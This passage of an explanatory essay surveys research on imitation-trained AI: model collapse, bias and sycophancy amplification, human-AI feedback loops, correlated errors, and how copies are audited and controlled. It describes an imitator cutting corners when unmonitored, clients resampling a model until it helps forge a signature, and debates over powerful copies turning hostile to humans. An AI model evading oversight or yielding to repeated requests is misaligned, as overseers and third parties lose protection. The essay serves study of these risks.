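The most dramatic results come from experiments that discard the human data after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this approach with adding each model's output to everything collected so far. They trained chains of small language models on children's stories. When new stories replaced the old ones, the test loss rose each round, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When the stories accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell.

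They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If the data are replaced, the error after n rounds is proportional to n. If the data accumulate, round i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first round, and the total never exceeds

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first round.

This result concerns random errors, which partly cancel as the data grow. A consistent lean doesn't cancel. Suppose every round adds a bias of d and as much model output as there was human data at the start, but people produce nothing new. The amplification after t rounds is then

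d · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(t + 1)),

which keeps growing, though slowly. With d = 0.02, it is about 0.06 after 10 rounds and 0.10 after 100. Keeping the old human data slows the drift, but stopping it requires new human data as well.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict the more reassuring results. It reports that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Much of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any loss of accuracy compared with training on real data alone, while others require the error to grow without limit. Synthetic data can easily cause collapse under the first definition but not the second.

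They forecast that synthetic data won't make future models useless, but that models will lose some rare kinds of data, and nobody knows how much or how fast. An experiment with pictures of faces by Gerstgrasser and colleagues fits this forecast. The later models still produced both men and women, but they apparently stopped producing details such as glasses, even when the data accumulated.

The effect also depends on the kind of synthetic text. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), one round of training on a mix of natural and rephrased text didn't degrade language models at foreseeable scales, but textbook-style text written by models often did.

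### Do biases grow in newer language models?

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model rewrite each biography by keeping the first 30 tokens and generating the rest at a temperature of 0.9. The next model continued training on these rewritten biographies, and the researchers repeated this for five rounds.

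The bias test had each model choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, for real biographies it hadn't seen. The gap score is the squared difference between the model's success rates for men and women, averaged over professions. It rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds, while the score of a model that kept training on the human biographies stayed between about 11 and 13. The models got worse at recognizing male nurses relative to female nurses, and worse at recognizing female professors relative to male professors.

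After one round, the gap had reached 15.8, but the model's score on a general knowledge test had hardly changed. That score later fell from 42% to 32%. A developer who watched only the training data would have missed both problems, because text from the previous model was easier for each new model to predict than human text.

Other results from the same experiment are less clear. When the models wrote whole biographies from three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. On a separate test, the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite in 57.8% of cases at the start and 55.6% at the end. The experiment also used only one small model and one collection of biographies.

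A broader test found that repeated imitation rarely strengthens a trait. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave Qwen and Llama models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. In each cycle, they sampled text from the latest model and used it to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later counted as amplification. When the models wrote free-form documents, amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials. Usually the trait stayed about the same or faded.

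The exceptions among chat-style trials did not replicate reliably. When Roe and colleagues repeated one case of growing optimism ten times with different random numbers, the growth never recurred. Growing sycophancy recurred in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the model that started the chain. Growth often came with incoherence, and the most optimistic model ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

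Preference training gave a different result. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues used DPO to make the current model favor its own latest answers over the original model's. The traits grew across a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed fairly coherent. Continual training can add to a trait's log-odds in every cycle, which would explain the growth. If each cycle added 1 to the log-odds, a trait that appeared in 10% of answers would appear in 23%, 45%, 69% and then 86%. When each cycle started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

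Roe and colleagues used small datasets, so their results may not carry over to pretraining. But the results suggest that repeatedly updating a model to match what users like is riskier than training new models partly on old models' text.

### When people learn from the model

Feedback can also pass through people, who may pick up a model's bias and then produce more biased data themselves. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in three steps:

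1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. A neural network learned from these 5,000 judgments. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Another 50 people judged 450 sets. For the last 300, they also saw the network's answer after giving their own and could then change their minds.

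The people in the third step initially chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with the network, they chose it 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block. These figures include only the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just deferring to the network.

Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in place of the network. The middle group learned from the original group's answers and chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the original group. The people who then saw the middle group's answers showed no significant increase in bias.

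The network's role was closer to sharpening than to imitation, because it always gave its top answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it gave that answer every time. An imitator that sampled its answers would have said "more sad" 53% of the time. The experiment shows that people can absorb a bias after a classifier has amplified it, but it does not show that faithful imitation would start the loop.

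People also chose "more sad" less often when they thought the network's answers came from another person. In the last block, they chose it 55.3% of the time, compared with 61.4% when they knew the answers came from the network.

The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, which showed White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Glickman and Sharot had people choose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, before and after brief exposure to these pictures. The share who chose White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

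People can learn from accurate systems in the same way. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high pushed their estimates upward. They thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the measured influence was about the same.

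This breaks the feedback theorem's assumption that people's new examples stay as they were. In the faces task, people moved about two fifths of the way from their own starting rate to the network's. If human examples carried two fifths of the models' amplification instead of none, the limit for d = 0.02 and 80% model-made data would rise from 0.10 to about 0.17. This estimate is rough because Glickman and Sharot didn't measure how long the bias lasted or train another network on the more biased answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a fuller version of the loop, in which a model's outputs change what people prefer and their new preferences determine which data the next model is trained on.

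## Does the same error rate mean the same harm?

Suppose a developer avoids sharpening, later training and feedback loops, and ends up with an imitator that makes each error exactly as often as its demonstrator. By the linearity argument, its answers do as much harm on average as the demonstrator's. But that argument relies on scoring each answer separately and giving an error the same score whoever makes it. The total harm can still differ if the imitator answers far more questions, if people can keep asking until it errs, if many errors come at once, or if nobody can catch them.

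### Volume and repetition

The adviser might give 50,000 answers in his career. If he does something disastrous once in ten million answers, there is a 0.5% chance that he ever does it. A model with the same error rate would do it about 100 times in a billion answers.

At the same error rate, a model that gives a billion answers makes as many errors as 20,000 human advisers who give a billion answers between them. Volume alone therefore doesn't make a model more harmful than the people it replaces. The total number of errors rises when the model answers questions that nobody would have paid an adviser to answer, but those extra answers also bring benefits.

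Testing is harder when a model will answer far more questions than its developer can try. A developer who tries 1,000 questions without seeing a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows three million failures in a billion answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would respond to each test question with some unwanted behavior, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, so they could forecast failures for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

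Repetition is a different problem, because it can raise the harm from a single client. An answer that comes up 1% of the time appears at least once in 100 independent tries with probability

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

A human adviser would dismiss a client who kept asking for a forged signature long before the hundredth request. An imitator that starts every conversation afresh has no memory of its earlier refusals, so the client can keep asking until it agrees. Each response is a faithful sample of how a person would respond to a first request, but the client is running best-of-n by selecting the response he wants.

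Searching for a question the model fails on can work even better. A 1% failure rate could mean a 1% chance of failure on every question, or certain failure on one question in 100. In the second case, anyone who finds one of those questions can cause the failure every time. Swindlers also look for weak spots in people, but they can't test their approach on thousands of copies of the victim. The developer can run the same search before release and fix what it finds, but an attacker needs only one weak spot that the developer missed.

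### A thousand advisers or a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 advisers each have a 1% chance of getting a certain question wrong. Their errors might be independent, or they might all come from one shared cause:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong answers | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody is wrong | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that everybody is wrong | practically zero | 1% |
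| Chance that three advisers in a row are wrong | 1 in a million | 1% |

Shared errors aren't worse in every respect, since most of the time nobody is wrong. They are worse when harm grows faster than the number of errors. For example, a bank may be able to absorb ten bad loans but not a thousand. Shared errors also make second opinions useless. Suppose three doctors each miss a diagnosis 1% of the time, and the patient is harmed only if all three miss it. Harm is then 10,000 times as likely when they share their errors as when they err independently, even though each doctor's error rate is the same.

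Copies of one model don't necessarily make the same errors. If 1,000 copies of the adviser's imitator get the same routine question and each samples its own answer, about 100 answer recklessly. With greedy decoding, all 1,000 give the same answer, good or bad. Errors in learning are harder to avoid, because every copy has the same wrong probabilities.

Using several different models instead of one does less to make errors independent than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had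 different designs.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even stronger effect in forecasting. The errors of three models on 568 yes-or-no questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 is hard to interpret because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so the same outcome is part of every forecaster's error on a question. If half of the events happen and two forecasters make independent random forecasts that average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The human range also comes from another study, so the two figures may not be comparable.

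### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. The obvious danger is a rare shock that hits everyone, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm without one. In their model, two firms hire from the same candidates, and each can use either a shared algorithm or a slightly less accurate one of its own. In some cases, each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two people they hire would be better on average if both firms used their own algorithms, because two separate judgments contain more information than one judgment used twice.

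Imitators often share training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. Results were mixed for systems built from the same general-purpose model, and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, used it to rank real resumes for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, though, so every firm should have rejected them.

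*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the most thorough reply to these worries. Raghavan also coauthored the 2021 proof. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms employers use, though a shared algorithm changes which people those are. They also object to comparing a shared algorithm with independent human judges, because human errors are correlated too. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so an applicant may meet the same prejudice at every firm.

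Hedden and Raghavan also tested an improved shared algorithm, which averaged the estimates of all the separate ones. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms chose better candidates than an ordinary shared one, but the averaging algorithm did best. Collecting all that information may cost too much in practice. They take more seriously the objection that a shared system that always picks whoever looks best never produces evidence about the people it underrates. An imitator that samples would at least pick unusual candidates about as often as people do, while a sharpened one would pick them less often.

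A developer could also train several imitators. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have multiple equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. But better models tend to make similar errors, which limits how much this approach can help.

Markets may correct some of the sameness. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which language models act for the shippers. Their choices on the first day were as uniform as the theory predicts, but whether they stayed uniform depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. However, language models may respond less than people do to incentives to differ. The paper cites a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues that used games rewarding players for being different. People diversified, while the models stayed about as similar as before.

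### Law, colleagues and limited power

The adviser can work only so many hours before he tires, and he runs only one office. His colleagues see his letters, and his clients can sue him. These limits and checks keep the harm from his errors small, and a model with the same error rate may not face them.

One advantage of imitation is that institutions already have ways to handle human error. Appeals, second signatures and malpractice insurance exist because people make certain mistakes at roughly known rates, and an imitator makes the same ones. An optimizer might find a fault in its score that no institution has dealt with before. But these checks also depend on work being done at human speed. A supervisor who reads every tenth letter an employee writes couldn't do the same for a model that writes a million a day.

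People's recorded behavior reflects the checks on them. If the adviser is careful because his supervisor reads his letters, a model trained on those letters will be careful even without a supervisor. But if he cuts corners when nobody checks his work, a good imitator will do the same when its instructions make clear that nobody is checking.

Copies of one model are easier to audit than people. If a failure occurs in 1% of answers, an auditor needs 299 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Auditing 1,000 human advisers who each have their own habits takes 299 answers from each, or 299,000 in total, while 299 answers are enough for 1,000 copies of one model. A repair to the model also reaches every copy, even if the repair is botched.

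In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave a reason to expect learned behavior to be fairly predictable. He argued that a learned habit can take any form, while optimization pushes toward extremes, where small flaws in a goal matter most. Image classifiers make bizarre mistakes on pictures designed to fool them but handle most new pictures reasonably well. He also recommended against giving a system new powers and new abilities at the same time, because tests of the old system may not apply to the new one.

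It is still unclear what a human-like system would do with a great deal of power. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, Michael Cohen proposed recording households of people working on computers, training imitators on the recordings, and running many fast copies to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. A commenter called shminux replied that people are fairly harmless only while they have little power over others. On this view, a group of powerful imitators would soon become a clique hostile to real humans.

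Wei Dai, a computer engineer, added that an imitator might work out that it is an imitator. No demonstrator has ever been in that situation, and a real person might panic. Cohen's design would call in the real people whenever it expected to learn much from their answer. But the copies would run much faster than people, so the people called in could review only a small part of what had happened.

Cohen thought that people could control even seven billion such copies. Whoever runs them decides what they see, can reward them using almost no resources, and can watch everything they do, which he called "a dictator's dream". He compared this to maintaining power over a vast number of humans, which, judging from history, is possible. Dai knew of no very robust solution to that problem and worried that the job might corrupt the people in charge. He remained skeptical but thought the idea might be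 worth including among other approaches.

Cohen and Hutter later argued that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. That may be because nobody was able to, in which case history is little evidence of what an imitator would do if it could. Carlsmith called making anyone, human or AI, an all-powerful ruler "a dicey game". Equal error rates in ordinary work don't show that an imitator would be safe with such power, since the demonstrators never held it.

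### Imitators that keep learning

People also learn on the job, and it isn't clear that an imitator can do so and remain an imitator. In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this objection to a plan that relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. He argued that an imitator with fixed weights captures a person at one moment, but not the years in which that person masters a new field. If developers add a separate method of learning, the result is only partly an imitator, and the safety argument no longer covers it. For example, if a program learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts and then keeps training to raise its score, it will quickly stop being kind to them.

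The plan's author replied that he wanted a system trained by imitation alone, which would copy how people learn along with everything else. Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Once AlphaZero reached grandmaster strength at chess, researchers would train another model on the whole record of its improvement, freeze that model's weights, and see whether it could continue the improvement to far beyond human level. Both agreed that this model would fail, but the plan's author thought that future imitators could succeed if they had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

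In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy any learning process. But he argues that a real model with frozen weights would have to reproduce, in its temporary activity alone, what another system achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. Some commenters answered that a model can write notes for itself and build on them later. Byrnes doubts that this is enough, because the model has to understand the notes afresh each time it reads them. He predicts that a model trained on text without any linear algebra couldn't extend the subject from a textbook in its prompt. He knew of nobody who had run that experiment.

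The outcome matters for error rates as well as for extinction. A frozen imitator keeps the adviser's old error rates, while one that learns from rewards can move away from them, even under the kind of penalty Cohen and colleagues studied. An imitator that learned exactly as people do would avoid both problems, but it would change as people change, for better or worse. The plan's author acknowledged that faithfully imitating someone for 1,000 years might be hard. Nobody has lived that long, so the imitator's error rate over that period couldn't be compared with a real person's.
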